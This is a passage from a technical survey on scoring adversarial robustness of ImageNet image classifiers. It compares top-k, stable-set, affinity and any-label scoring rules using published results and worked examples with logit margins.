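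No published study appears to rank the same robust ImageNet models at several values of k under attacks built for each k. The closest evidence comes from ImageNet-Patch, which uses fixed stickers. The six networks reported earlier rank in the same order at k = 1, 5 and 10, although the gap between the adversarially trained ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet shrinks from 1.7 points to 0.9 and then to 0.2. The six networks' scores are mostly far apart, so their order was unlikely to change.

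Switching from top-1 to top-5 scoring can reverse the ranking of two attacks. In Zhang and Wu's results, the long Carlini-Wagner search beats FGSM by 100% to 80.7% at top-1. At top-5, it removes the label in only 13.0% of cases, while FGSM, which changes the image much more, does so in 62.2%. The ranking of models at the top of a leaderboard could also reverse, because their scores are so close. RobustBench's top two ImageNet models are six images apart, so the second would take the lead if it gained seven more images from top-5 scoring than the first did.

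## Can a set of labels be required to stay stable instead of one label?

Top-5 scoring checks only that the correct label stays among the top five predictions, so an attacked image can pass even when the first prediction is a toaster that isn't in the image. Another option is to require the set of top labels to stay the same. Leino and Fredrikson (2021) propose this in *Relaxing Local Robustness*, motivated by photographs of two subjects. They argue that which subject's label counts as correct may be arbitrary, so the classifier doesn't need to separate the two labels strictly.

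Keeping two labels apart also has a drawback. The answer has to change somewhere, as it does when the crop slides from the mouse to the keyboard, and a classifier that answers only when it can prove its answer is stable has to abstain around that point. If the two classes overlap, real photographs fall there. Leino and Fredrikson illustrate this with artificial data in four overlapping classes. A network trained for single-label robustness has to reject some of the real data points, while a network that is allowed to guarantee a pair of classes labels the points as accurately as an ordinary network does.

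### Stable sets

Write $T_k(x)$ for the set of k highest-scoring classes, as before. A classifier is top-k robust at $x$ if this set never changes within the budget:

$$T_k(x') = T_k(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } \|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon$$

The order inside the set doesn't matter. With k = 1, this is ordinary local robustness.

Keeping the top-k set unchanged can get harder as k grows, even though top-k accuracy gets easier. Suppose a network gives "golden retriever" a logit of 9.0, "Labrador retriever" 5.2 and "tennis ball" 5.0, and an attacker can change the gap between any two logits by at most 1. "Golden retriever" always stays first, so the network is top-1 robust. But "tennis ball" can overtake "Labrador retriever", which changes the top-2 set, so the network isn't top-2 robust.

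Leino and Fredrikson therefore let k vary up to a limit K. In their description, a classifier has relaxed top-K robustness at $x$ if it is top-k robust there for at least one k from 1 to K:

$$\text{there is a } k \le K \text{ such that } T_k(x') = T_k(x) \text{ for every } x' \text{ with } \|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon$$

This does relax ordinary robustness, because a network that is top-1 robust passes for any K.

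The paper's formal definition is weaker than its description. It requires only that for every altered image $x'$ there is some k with $T_k(x') = T_k(x)$, so k may differ from one altered image to another. Suppose K = 2 and a network ranks mouse, keyboard and desk in that order. One change to the image swaps mouse and keyboard in the ranking but keeps the top-2 set. Another swaps keyboard and desk but keeps the top answer. If no permitted change alters both sets at once, the network meets the formal definition, even though neither "mouse" alone nor the pair of mouse and keyboard is stable under all changes. The paper's certificate fixes one k for all changes, so it proves the stronger property, which is what "relaxed top-K robustness" means from here on.

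The three attacked outputs for the desk photograph compare as follows at K = 5.

| Output | First answer | Smallest top-k set that survives | Result at K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Computer keyboard | Mouse and keyboard (k = 2) | Pass |
| B | Toaster | None, since every new set contains the toaster | Fail |
| C | Desk | None, since every new set lacks the mouse | Fail |

A pass here means only that this particular change does no harm, since robustness requires one set to stay stable under every permitted change. Unlike top-5 scoring, the rule fails output B for including the toaster. It also fails output C, even though all five of its answers are in the photograph. At K = 6, output C would pass and B would still fail, but only because the example lists six visible objects.

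A stable set also helps the online shop that blocks photographs of revolvers. If the software guarantees the set "revolver, desk", the shop can block the listing even if a seller gets "desk" to rank above "revolver".

### How a network certifies its own set

The certificate bounds how far an attacker can move the gap between two logits, $f_j - f_i$. The gap's Lipschitz constant, $\Lambda_{ji}$, is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change to the input, so a change of size ε can move the gap by at most $\varepsilon\Lambda_{ji}$. In the linear version of the desk photograph, this bound was about 0.63 for every pair of classes at a budget of 4/255.

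For a deep network, Leino and Fredrikson measure changes in L2 and multiply the largest stretch each layer can produce to get a bound for the whole network. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on such networks, warn that this bound is typically far too high, which makes the certificates small. Leino and Fredrikson therefore include the bound in the training objective, so that the network learns weights that make the bound reasonably tight.

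For each k, the program takes every class in the top-k set and checks whether any class outside could overtake it. The smallest margin decides:

$$m_k(x) = \min_{j \in T_k(x)} \Big[ f_j(x) - \max_{i \notin T_k(x)} \big( f_i(x) + \varepsilon \Lambda_{ji} \big) \Big]$$

If $m_k(x)$ is positive, no outside class can enter, and the set is stable. The program then takes the best margin over all permitted sizes, $m(x) = \max_{k \le K} m_k(x)$. For the desk photograph and K = 5, the margins are:

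| k | Class added to the set | Its logit | Highest logit outside the set | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computer mouse | 8.0 | 7.7 | −0.33 |
| 2 | Computer keyboard | 7.7 | 6.0 | **1.07** |
| 3 | Desk | 6.0 | 5.5 | −0.13 |
| 4 | Cellular telephone | 5.5 | 5.0 | −0.13 |
| 5 | Sweatshirt | 5.0 | 4.5 | −0.13 |

The best margin is 1.07, so the classifier can guarantee the set of mouse and keyboard. With an ordinary certificate, which uses only the first row, it would abstain.

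Leino and Fredrikson build abstention into the network as an extra class, whose logit is the highest ordinary logit minus $m(x)$. In this example, the extra class's logit is 8.0 − 1.07 = 6.93, which is below the mouse's 8.0, so the network answers. When $m(x)$ is negative, the extra class scores highest and the network abstains. Abstaining doesn't prove that an attack exists, because the Lipschitz bound may overstate what an attacker can do.

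The check takes little more computation than one ordinary run of the network, whereas computing the top-k certificate of Jia and colleagues requires classifying 100,000 noisy copies of each image. The check's guarantee also holds with certainty, not just with high probability.

The method's weakness is that it needs a clear gap somewhere among the first K + 1 logits, and crowded photographs may not have one. Suppose the desk scored 7.2 instead of 6.0, the phone 6.7, the sweatshirt 6.2 and the T-shirt 5.7. Neighbours in the ranking would then be at most 0.5 apart, so all five margins would be negative and the network would abstain. But the desk would trail the mouse by 0.8, so a permitted change could put only the mouse or the keyboard first, and both are correct answers.

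### Why the certificate ignores the true label

The certificate does not depend on which label is correct. Leino and Fredrikson object that Jia and colleagues evaluate their guarantee for the true label, which nobody knows when the classifier is used on a new photograph. They add that top-k accuracy is useful because any of the k classes might be correct, so a guarantee should protect all of them.

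The objection holds for a deployed system but not for a benchmark, where every image has a label. Even in deployment, the mathematics of Jia and colleagues works for any chosen class, so a classifier could certify that its own first answer stays in the top k. That would still protect only one class, and later work has the same limit. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes certificates against stickers that guarantee that one given label stays in the top k.

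Without the true label, the certificate proves that the prediction is stable, not that it is correct. Brau and colleagues note that if a network is confidently wrong about an image, it stays confidently wrong throughout the certified neighbourhood.

Robust conformal prediction guarantees how often a set of labels contains the true one under attack, but the set itself may change. Standard conformal prediction uses labelled examples to decide how many classes a network must list for the true label to be among them at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (Massena, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) extends such guarantees to attacked images and tests its method on ImageNet. The guarantees hold on average over many images.

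### Affinity sets

Relaxed top-K robustness accepts any stable set, even if its classes are unrelated. Leino and Fredrikson's second definition, affinity robustness, restricts which classes can appear together. It relies on a specified collection of affinity sets, which are groups of classes within which the answer may change. A classifier has affinity robustness at $x$ if some top-k set is stable and lies entirely within one of these groups. The groups may overlap, and each class normally belongs to at least one.

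The definition doesn't specify the groups, so whoever designs the model or the benchmark has to choose them in advance. Leino and Fredrikson suggest using an existing class hierarchy, or grouping classes that look alike or tend to occur in the same picture. The choice determines which label changes count as successful attacks. If the hierarchy puts dog breeds together, a change of breed wouldn't count, but a change from the dog to the tennis ball beside it probably would.

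Groups of labels whose objects often appear together suit multi-object photographs better, but they apply to every image. If "computer mouse" and "computer keyboard" share a group, a switch between them counts as stable even in a photograph that shows only a mouse. A designer would also need very many groups to cover the combinations in ordinary photographs.

The same freedom can make a test stricter where mistakes are more serious. For example, the designer of the shop's filter could put "revolver" in its own group. *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (2023) takes a related approach, in which the designer specifies which mistakes matter, such as any change away from one sensitive class.

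### Results on three small-image datasets

Leino and Fredrikson trained networks for each kind of guarantee on three datasets. EuroSAT has ten classes of land use in satellite images. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes in 20 broader groups called superclasses, and Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes. The L2 budget was 0.141, or 36/255. "Certified accuracy" in the table is the share of images with both a guarantee and a correct answer, and "clean accuracy" is the accuracy on images that haven't been attacked. Most figures are averages over ten runs.

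| Dataset | Guarantee | Certified accuracy | Abstains | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | One label | 74.9% | 20.4% | 86.2% |
| EuroSAT | Relaxed top-3 | 90.8% | 7.3% | 98.7% |
| EuroSAT | Affinity: highway, river | 79.8% | 17.0% | 91.7% |
| EuroSAT | Affinity: highway, river, crops | 81.9% | 15.1% | 93.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | One label | 28.1% | 64.0% | 47.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Relaxed top-5 | 36.0% | 56.2% | 70.6% |
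| CIFAR-100 | Affinity: superclasses | 32.3% | 59.9% | 52.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | One label | 22.4% | 63.9% | 34.6% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Relaxed top-5 | 27.7% | 44.7% | 53.7% |

The one-label result for Tiny-ImageNet comes from an earlier paper, and its value is uncertain. Leino and Fredrikson give it as 21.0%, but *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2023) lists 22.4% for the same method. The table uses 22.4% and takes the other two numbers in the row from Leino and Fredrikson.

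As Leino and Fredrikson point out, each row defines a correct answer differently, so part of every gain comes from more lenient scoring. For the relaxed networks, an answer is correct if the original label is anywhere in the largest set that the network can guarantee. A network can therefore guarantee a wrong top label and still be scored as correct because its guaranteed set of five includes the original label. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rises by 23.3 points under the relaxed criterion, about three times the 7.9-point rise in certified accuracy.

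On Tiny-ImageNet, the relaxed network guarantees a stable set of labels for 55.3% of images, but only about half of those sets are correct, meaning that they contain the original label. Some of the others may name a different object that is in the picture, which this measure counts as an error, as top-1 scoring does.

Leino and Fredrikson report that about 80% of the certified images in EuroSAT and CIFAR-100 have a top-1 guarantee, and that guarantees become rarer as the set of labels grows.

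They also argue that relaxed training helps a network learn robust boundaries in general. On CIFAR-100, the relaxed network gives a top-1 guarantee to 5% of the images that the one-label network rejects, or about 3% of all images. But they don't report how many images lost a top-1 guarantee. If 80% of the relaxed network's certified images have a top-1 guarantee, that is about 35% of the CIFAR-100 test set, compared with 36% for the one-label network. The same calculation for EuroSAT gives about 74% for the relaxed network and 80% for the one-label network. On these rounded figures, relaxed training changes which images get a top-1 guarantee but doesn't increase the number that do. The overall gain comes from images that now get a guarantee for a larger set of labels.

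Their other evidence concerns affinity training. They say 22% of the images certified by the relaxed CIFAR-100 network have a guaranteed set that isn't contained in any single superclass. Rejecting those images would raise the network's abstention rate from 56.2% to about 66%, but the network trained on superclasses abstains on only 59.9%.

The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit. A single class always fits within its own superclass, so an image with a top-1 guarantee can't fail the rule. At most about 20% of certified images could therefore fail, and some of those have larger sets that also fit within one superclass, such as dolphin and whale. Leino and Fredrikson may have judged each image by its largest guaranteed set. Training for particular groups still seems likely to help with those groups.

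### Highways, rivers and fields

EuroSAT provides the clearest case for stable sets. Each 64-by-64-pixel image has one label, but an image labelled "highway" may also show the fields or houses beside the road. The one-label network rejected 39% of the highway images in the test set. The relaxed network, with K = 3, certified 72% of those rejected images.

Many of the new guarantees make sense. For a road through farmland, the guaranteed set was "highway" and "annual crop", and for a road near a neighbourhood, it was "highway" and "residential buildings". An attacker can change which of the two labels ranks first but can't bring "forest" or "lake" into the set. As with the dog and the ball, the set describes the picture better than either label alone.

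Other sets may reflect uncertainty about what a single object is. The network often grouped "river" with "highway", and Leino and Fredrikson show a river and a road that look much alike at this resolution. Such a patch may contain only one of the two. The certificate doesn't distinguish this case from one where every class in the set is present. Leino and Fredrikson judged the sets by looking at examples and didn't count how many contained only classes that were present.

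Their affinity sets for EuroSAT have the same ambiguity. In the first version, each class shares a group with "highway" and "river", which raises certified accuracy by about five points. The second version also groups the two crop classes together, which raises it by seven points over the one-label network. Since the groups apply to every image, an attacker may also change the label of a forest picture with no road in it from "forest" to "highway" without breaking the rule.

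### What about full-size ImageNet?

None of these tests uses images as large as those in RobustBench's ImageNet benchmark. CIFAR-100 images are 32×32 pixels, and those in the other two datasets are 64×64. Tiny-ImageNet is the closest to that benchmark, but it has a fifth of the classes, and each image has about a twelfth of the pixels.

Researchers have since applied the method to full-size images, but only for single labels. Hu, Zou and colleagues, including Leino and Fredrikson, certified 35.0% of ImageNet's validation images at the same L2 budget of 36/255. They say that robust single-label assignment is problematic for photographs with several meaningful objects, and name robust top-k accuracy as one alternative, but their main results don't include it. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) raised the figure to 41.2% with a two-billion-parameter network, and certified 22.4% at a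 budget of 1. These results also count only the top label. No published study appears to report relaxed top-K robustness on full-size ImageNet.

Such a result would take little computation to produce for an existing network, because the relaxed certificate uses the same logits and Lipschitz bounds as the ordinary one. Hu, Zou and colleagues certified all 50,000 validation images in less than a minute. The relaxed score couldn't be lower than the one-label score, since every correct answer with a top-1 guarantee would still count. The increase would show how often the one-label certificate fails only because a few classes are nearly tied.

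It wouldn't show what happens at RobustBench's budget for ImageNet. An L2 change of 36/255, spread evenly over a 224-by-224-pixel photograph, moves each colour value by less than a tenth of one of the 255 steps, while RobustBench allows four steps. At that budget, researchers would have to rely on attacks, and AutoAttack isn't designed to break sets. For the desk photograph, a suitable attack would need to disturb each of the five top-k sets in turn, for example by raising the score for "desk" above the score for "keyboard" to break the pair. The image would pass only if at least one of the sets stayed the same under every attack.

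## What changes if naming any object in the image counts as correct?

A set of labels is stable only if there is a clear gap somewhere in the ranking, and the ranking for a crowded photograph may not have one. Any-label scoring avoids this problem because the first answer only has to name any object in the photograph.

Any-label robust accuracy is the share of images on which no permitted change produces a first answer outside the label set:

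$$\text{any-label robust accuracy}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\, i : F(x') \in L(x_i) \ \text{ for every } x' \text{ with } \|x' - x_i\| \le \varepsilon \,\}$$

A classifier may answer "computer mouse" for one altered version of an image and "computer keyboard" for the next, and both answers count as correct if the image contains both objects. The formula uses the label set of the unaltered image, which is fair as long as the perturbation budget is too small to add or hide an object.

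Counting any object in the image as correct is the same as top-1 scoring when the original label is the only valid one, and more lenient when it is one of several. When the original label is wrong, this rule can be stricter and lower a model's score. For example, the photograph of a suspension bridge and a cliff is labeled "pier", so a network that consistently answers "pier" passes under top-1 scoring but fails under this rule.

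### An attack that fits the rule

To break an image under this rule, an attacker has to raise some absent class above every class in the label set. The margin to maximise is

$$A(x') = \max_{c \notin L(x)} f(x')_c \;-\; \max_{l \in L(x)} f(x')_l$$

and the attack succeeds when $A(x')$ is positive. The three attacked outputs for the desk photograph score as follows.

| Output | First answer | Highest logit of a visible object | Toaster's logit | Margin | Result |
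|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Computer keyboard | 8.0 | 1.0 | −7.0 | Pass |
| B | Toaster | 7.5 | 9.0 | +1.5 | Fail |
| C | Desk | 7.0 | 1.0 | −6.0 | Pass |

Attack C was the most successful of the three by the top-1 margin. If naming any object in the image counts as correct, C fails and only the attack whose output names a toaster succeeds.

The usual cross-entropy loss suits this goal badly, because it lowers the original label and mostly raises the strongest rival, even when that rival is also in the picture. A better loss is minus the logarithm of $P_L$, the total probability of all the listed classes. Its gradient is

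$$\nabla_x(-\log P_L) = \sum_{c \notin L} p_c\, \nabla_x z_c \;-\; \frac{1 - P_L}{P_L} \sum_{l \in L} p_l\, \nabla_x z_l$$

This loss pushes every listed class down and every absent class up. In the desk example, the toaster is the only class it raises. The attacker should still use the margin to check for success. If six listed classes have 12% each and the toaster has 28%, the listed classes hold 72% of the probability, but the top prediction is "toaster".

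An attacker can also target absent classes one at a time. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) describes MultiTargeted, an attack that runs a separate search against each wrong class, with 20 random starts of 200 steps each. It reduced one network's accuracy to 56.30%, compared with 61.10% under untargeted PGD. To adapt it, an attacker would replace the original label's logit with the highest logit in the label set and skip the classes in that set as targets. With eight labels, 992 targets remain, which would take almost four million steps per image, so in practice the attacker needs a shortlist of targets.

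AutoAttack's target classes, the nine that score highest after the original label, are unsuitable here because up to seven of them could be correct answers for the desk photograph. An adapted version would target the nine highest-scoring classes absent from the image. The attack in *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* is a precedent, although the groups of classes it has to avoid are the same for every image.

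*TkML-AP* (Hu, Ke and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to the attack described here. Its method looks for the smallest change that pushes every true label out of the top k. At k = 1, it succeeds exactly when the first answer is not a true label, which is when the any-label rule marks the answer wrong. The paper tested this case on COCO, using a single pattern shared by all images. COCO photographs have an average of 3.67 labels each, out of 80 classes. The pattern made an ordinary ResNet-50 put an absent class first on 86.5% of 1,000 photographs that it had got right without the pattern. Accepting any object therefore gives an ordinary network little protection.

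A proof of any-label robustness is also possible with the Lipschitz bounds that Leino and Fredrikson use. It is enough that one listed class $l$ leads every absent class by more than an attacker can close:

$$f_l(x) > \max_{c \notin L(x)} \big( f_c(x) + \varepsilon \Lambda_{cl} \big) \quad \text{for some } l \in L(x)$$

Another listed class may overtake $l$, but no class absent from the image can. In the linear desk example, the mouse leads the toaster by 7.0 and an attacker can reduce that lead by at most 0.63, so the image is certain to pass. Unlike a stable-set guarantee, this proof requires the true label set, so it works for a benchmark but not for a new photograph.

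### Why rescoring old attacks isn't enough

Rescoring the images that AutoAttack saved against the new label set would give too high a score. AutoAttack stops at its first success, which may only change the answer to another object in the image, such as a keyboard, and the new label set counts that as correct.

The saved results still settle some images.

| Result of the old attack | Under any-label scoring | Further attack needed? |
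|---|---|---|
| Answer changed to an absent class | Fails | No |
| Answer changed to another listed class | Undecided | Yes, continuing towards absent classes |
| No change found, original label valid | No failure found | Only as a check on the old attack |
| No change found, original label invalid | Fails | No |
| Answer on the unaltered image differs from the original label but is listed | Undecided | Yes, from the start |
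| Answer on the unaltered image is absent | Fails | No |

AutoAttack skips images that the model gets wrong before any attack, which for RobustBench's leading ImageNet model is 1,069 of the 5,000 images. Some of those wrong answers probably name another object in the image. Rescoring them as correct without rerunning AutoAttack would count those images as robust even though they were never attacked.

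Hu, Ke and colleagues measured how misleading such a mismatch can be, though for top-k scoring. They built attacks for k = 3 on COCO and PASCAL VOC, which has 20 classes, and scored them at k = 5.

| Dataset | Built for k = 3, scored at k = 3 | Built for k = 3, scored at k = 5 | Built for k = 5, scored at k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | 99.6% | 3.6% | 99.3% |
| COCO | 100% | 26.5% | 100% |

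Reusing the k = 3 attacks on PASCAL VOC to test k = 5 would suggest that the network withstands attack on 96.4% of images, but the true figure is at most 0.7%. These attacks search for the smallest change that succeeds, so the gap would probably be smaller with attacks that use the whole perturbation budget.

Older attacks on ImageNet also often change the prediction to a class the network already ranked highly. In Ozbulak and colleagues' study of transferred attacks, 59.8% of the examples from one attack method were classified as one of the tested network's original top three classes.

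A weak attack can overstate robustness even if it has the right goal. Reznik and colleagues tested additional RobustBench models with 100 steps of PGD and with AutoAttack. For the listed models, top-1 accuracy was 2.3 to 6.0 points higher under PGD than under AutoAttack, and two models swapped places in the ranking. An attack with the wrong goal could distort a ranking at least as much.

### Neighbouring video frames

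An early robustness benchmark, *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* (Shankar, Dave and colleagues, 2019), already used the any-label rule. It tested classifiers on natural changes between video frames instead of adversarial attacks. Shankar, Dave and colleagues picked one anchor frame from each of several thousand videos and collected up to ten frames before it and ten after it, about 0.3 seconds in each direction. Four expert annotators removed neighbouring frames that didn't look like the anchor, for example because the camera had moved or a dog's face had come into view.

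The two resulting test sets are ImageNet-Vid-Robust, with 1,109 anchors, and YTBB-Robust, with 2,030. Both have a median of 20 similar frames per anchor. The videos behind YTBB-Robust came with only one label per frame, so the annotators added the missing ones. They changed the labels of 834 anchors, or 41%. The source of ImageNet-Vid-Robust already listed every object from its classes.

A classifier passes an anchor only if it names a listed object in every similar frame. Writing $S(a)$ for the similar frames of anchor $a$, the score is

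$$\frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\, i : F(b) \in L(a_i) \ \text{ for every } b \in S(a_i) \,\}$$

This is any-label robust accuracy measured over a short list of frames instead of all images within a perturbation budget. It also avoids the problem of weak attacks, because a program can check all 20 frames and find the worst one.

| Model | Vid-Robust, anchor | Worst frame | Loss | YTBB-Robust, anchor | Worst frame | Loss |
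|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 67.5% | 52.5% | 15.0 | 57.0% | 43.8% | 13.2 |
| Adversarially trained ResNeXt-101 | 54.3% | 40.8% | 13.5 | 53.6% | 43.2% | 10.4 |
| ResNet-50 tuned on video frames | 80.8% | 65.7% | 15.1 | 91.4% | 82.0% | 9.4 |
| ResNet-152 tuned on video frames | 84.8% | 70.2% | 14.6 | 92.9% | 84.7% | 8.2 |

ResNet-50's losses are fairly typical. In the full list of results, the median model loses about 17 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 15 on YTBB-Robust, although the paper's abstract gives 16 and 10.

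Even when any listed object counted as correct, the models still failed by naming something absent in at least one of a handful of frames that people judged to be nearly the same. Missing labels don't seem to have caused much of the accuracy loss either. The tuned ResNet-152 lost 10.0 points on YTBB-Robust before the human review and 8.2 after it. The review also discarded mislabelled and dissimilar frames, so the added labels probably explain only part of that difference.

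ImageNet-Vid-Robust has 30 classes and YTBB-Robust has 22, and these are much broader than ImageNet's. Any dog breed counts as "dog", so the remaining errors are more serious than confusing one breed with another. Fewer of the other objects in an image belong to one of the classes, so these results don't show how many failures would count as correct with 1,000 classes if naming any object in the image were enough.

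### Ordinary accuracy on the 2026 labels

Without an attack, researchers have used any-label scoring on ImageNet since Beyer and colleagues introduced the ReaL labels, and the score is known as ReaL accuracy. Volkov and colleagues use this version of the formula:

$$\text{Acc} = \frac{1}{|I \setminus N|} \sum_{i \in I \setminus N} \big[\, F(x_i) \in L^*(x_i) \,\big]$$

The bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. $I$ is the set of images, and $N$ contains those that show nothing from the 1,000 classes. $L^*$ is the label set plus any classes that mean the same thing, so "laptop" also counts when the label is "notebook computer".

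Volkov and colleagues scored ten models on the same 48,114 images, first against the original labels and then against ReImageNet's. The multimodal language models, which accept pictures as well as text, produced free-text answers, and a text encoder matched each answer to the nearest class name.

| Model | Type | Original labels | ReImageNet labels | Gain | Rank, old to new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
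| EVA-02 | Supervised | 91.33% | 91.38% | 0.05 | 1 to 1 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | Supervised | 89.82% | 90.52% | 0.70 | 2 to 2 |
| EfficientNetV2 | Supervised | 87.07% | 88.23% | 1.16 | 3 to 5 |
| SigLIP2-g | Image-text matching | 86.74% | 88.99% | 2.25 | 4 to 3 |
| DINOv3 | Supervised comparison with training images | 86.49% | 87.69% | 1.20 | 5 to 7 |
| SigLIP2 | Image-text matching | 85.82% | 88.43% | 2.61 | 6 to 4 |
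| SigLIP | Image-text matching | 84.87% | 87.86% | 2.99 | 7 to 6 |
| GPT-5.4 | Multimodal language model | 72.54% | 77.64% | 5.10 | 8 to 8 |
| Qwen3-VL | Multimodal language model | 70.95% | 77.04% | 6.09 | 9 to 9 |
| Gemma 4 | Multimodal language model | 69.48% | 74.87% | 5.39 | 10 to 10 |

The new labels raise the scores of models that never learned ImageNet's labelling conventions more than those of models that did. The ranking changes only in the middle, where the scores were close.

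EVA-02's net gain of 0.05 points, about 24 images, is the difference between much larger gains and losses. Of the 4,150 images whose original label is wrong but which have at least one valid label, the model gives a valid answer on 1,396. Those answers previously counted as errors, so for a net gain of only 24, EVA-02 must have lost at least 1,372 other images. It can lose an image only by giving an original label that ReImageNet rejects. The strongest supervised model therefore repeats the benchmark's wrong label on at least 1,372 of the 4,150 images, about a third.

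Robust networks on RobustBench are also trained on ImageNet's labels, so their accuracy before an attack may change little on average. Their accuracy under attack could change more, because an attack pushes the answer away from the label they were trained to predict.

### Images with no valid answer

Volkov and colleagues exclude images with no valid label. In March 2026, Kisel and colleagues had instead counted every answer on such images as correct, reasoning that there was nothing meaningful to check it against. Of the 31,250 images their labels covered, 1,345 (4.3%) had no valid class.

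The March rule helps weak models most, because they make more errors that it can count as correct. The gain reached 10.8 points for PaliGemma 2, the weakest model tested. Some of the March gains come from the empty images, where any answer counts as correct. Without those images, accuracy under the March labels would be about 89.6% instead of 90.0% for EVA-02, and 45.6% instead of 47.9% for PaliGemma 2.

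The March rule would be even worse under attack. If every answer is correct for an image, no attack can make a model's answer wrong, so the image would count as robust for every model. About 189 of RobustBench's 5,000 images should be like this. The ordinary ResNet-50, whose robust accuracy is 0.00%, would score about 3.8% without resisting any attacks. Excluding these images, as Volkov and colleagues do, avoids this problem.

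### How large the correction could be

Accepting a second label can help only on images that have one. In ReImageNet, 16,666 of the 48,114 images with a valid label (34.6%) have more than one. The other 31,448 still have a single correct answer, though the new label may correct the old one. If the second label must belong to a separate object, it can help on only 15,754 images (32.7%).

The possible gain is smaller for the leading RobustBench model, since it still classifies some images correctly under attack. If multi-label images are as common among the 947 images lost to the attack as in the whole validation set, about 316 of them have a second label. Even if the attack could never make the model name something absent from those 316 images, the model would regain only 6.3 points. The share of multi-label images might be higher among the 947, because crowded photographs give the attacker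 more labels that score almost as high as the correct one. The model could also gain some of the 1,069 images that it got wrong before the attack.

The true correction is probably well below the ceiling, since many attacks on multi-label images will end on a class that isn't in the image, or could with more effort. But the ceiling is more than 50 times the 0.12-point gap between the top two models, so a much smaller correction could change their order.

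### No robust accuracy on multi-label ImageNet

No published study appears to report any-label robust accuracy on ImageNet with an attack adapted to the label sets. The closest results measure any-label accuracy and robust accuracy separately. Amerehi and Healy (*Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training*, 2025) tested three versions of a ResNet-50 on the original and ReaL labels without an attack, and on the original labels alone under 40 steps of PGD.

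| Training | Error, original labels | Error, ReaL labels | Share of errors forgiven | Error under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.87% | 19.43% | 6.9% | 94.06% |
| Adversarial | 32.17% | 29.00% | 9.9% | 70.32% |
| Adversarial with extra labels for image transformations | 26.69% | 24.27% | 9.1% | 32.70% |

The fourth column is calculated from the two before it. Scoring with ReaL labels removes a somewhat larger share of the adversarially trained networks' errors, even without an attack. This fits the idea that robust networks more often err by naming another object in the picture, but the differences are small and ReaL also leaves out some images. The last network's error under PGD looks too low to trust. It would mean a robust accuracy of 67.3% at a stated budget nearly twice that used for RobustBench's much larger leading model, which reaches 59.68%. There is no accompanying AutoAttack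 result.

By contrast, *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* attacks several labels at once on COCO photographs, but it doesn't score only the first answer.

A study that combines the two would be practical now, since only the undecided images need a new attack.

### What the rule gives up

The most serious problem is that the rule treats every visible object as equally important. A seller who changes the top prediction from "revolver" to "desk" gets past the online shop's filter, but any-label scoring records no failure. Top-5 scoring at least requires "revolver" to stay in the top five, whereas any-label scoring would accept "desk" even if "revolver" had the lowest logit of all. In output C, the logit for "mouse" has already dropped by five points without affecting the result.

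The rule could also reward a network for learning to name common background objects, such as desks and T-shirts. That network would be hard to attack on many indoor photographs but useless to someone looking for a phone. The benchmark's designer can limit this by accepting fewer labels for some images. For the shop, "revolver" would be the only accepted answer for a photograph that shows one, whatever else is on the desk.

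Crowded photographs also become easier to defend in one sense. For a fixed network and photograph, adding a correct label never helps the attacker, because the absent class they choose must then outscore one more label, and they have one fewer class to choose from.

Volkov and colleagues found that accuracy stays roughly flat as the number of labels per image grows. EVA-02 gets 91.5% on images with one label, 90.7% with two and 92.3% with six or more, while DINOv3 drops from 89.0% to 84.4%. They explain that images with many labels tend to show complex scenes full of small objects, which cancels the advantage of having more right answers. It is unknown whether these effects also cancel out under attack.

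The score also depends heavily on who made the labels. Volkov and colleagues scored EVA-02 on the same collections of images using earlier labels and then ReImageNet's, each time leaving out images without a valid label.

| Earlier labels | Images in the collection | EVA-02, earlier labels | EVA-02, ReImageNet labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsipras and colleagues | 10,000 | 84.70% | 91.01% |
| Beyer and colleagues | 50,000 | 91.39% | 91.38% |
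| Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues | 20,000 | 96.34% | 91.18% |

One model's accuracy varies by almost 12 points on the earlier labels, while its score on the ReImageNet labels barely changes. The low figure may be due to Tsipras and colleagues giving their annotators few candidate labels to choose from, and the high figure may be due to Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues considering many.

Most of the benefit of extra labels comes from the larger objects. On multi-label images, EVA-02 scores 58.8% if only the label of the largest box counts, 84.7% with the two largest and 91.1% with all of them. An attacker may well push the answer towards smaller objects, so missing labels could matter more under attack. If an object's label is missing, an answer that correctly names the object is wrongly counted as a success for the attacker. Objects outside the central crop have the opposite effect, because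 naming them counts as correct even though they weren't in the network's input.

Volkov and colleagues call multi-label evaluation permissive and warn that its results aren't directly comparable with a decade of single-label scores. Robust accuracies are harder to convert than ordinary ones, because converting them takes the model and a new attack as well as the new labels. Later corrections to the labels would require repeating some of that work. If annotators remove "computer keyboard" from an image's label set, a saved answer of "computer keyboard" can be marked wrong without a new attack. But if they add "toaster" and the saved answer was "toaster", someone has to attack the image again.

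## What changes if the model must find every object?

Under all-object scoring, a model must list everything an image shows, and both omissions and wrong additions count as errors. Any-label scoring would pass a classifier that names the desk but misses the mouse. Some uses need the complete list. A chest X-ray may show several diseases at once, and naming one correctly doesn't make up for missing another. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Diagnostic Models by Adversarial Attack*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) attacked a network that checks X-rays for 14 diseases and found it vulnerable.

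### One decision per class

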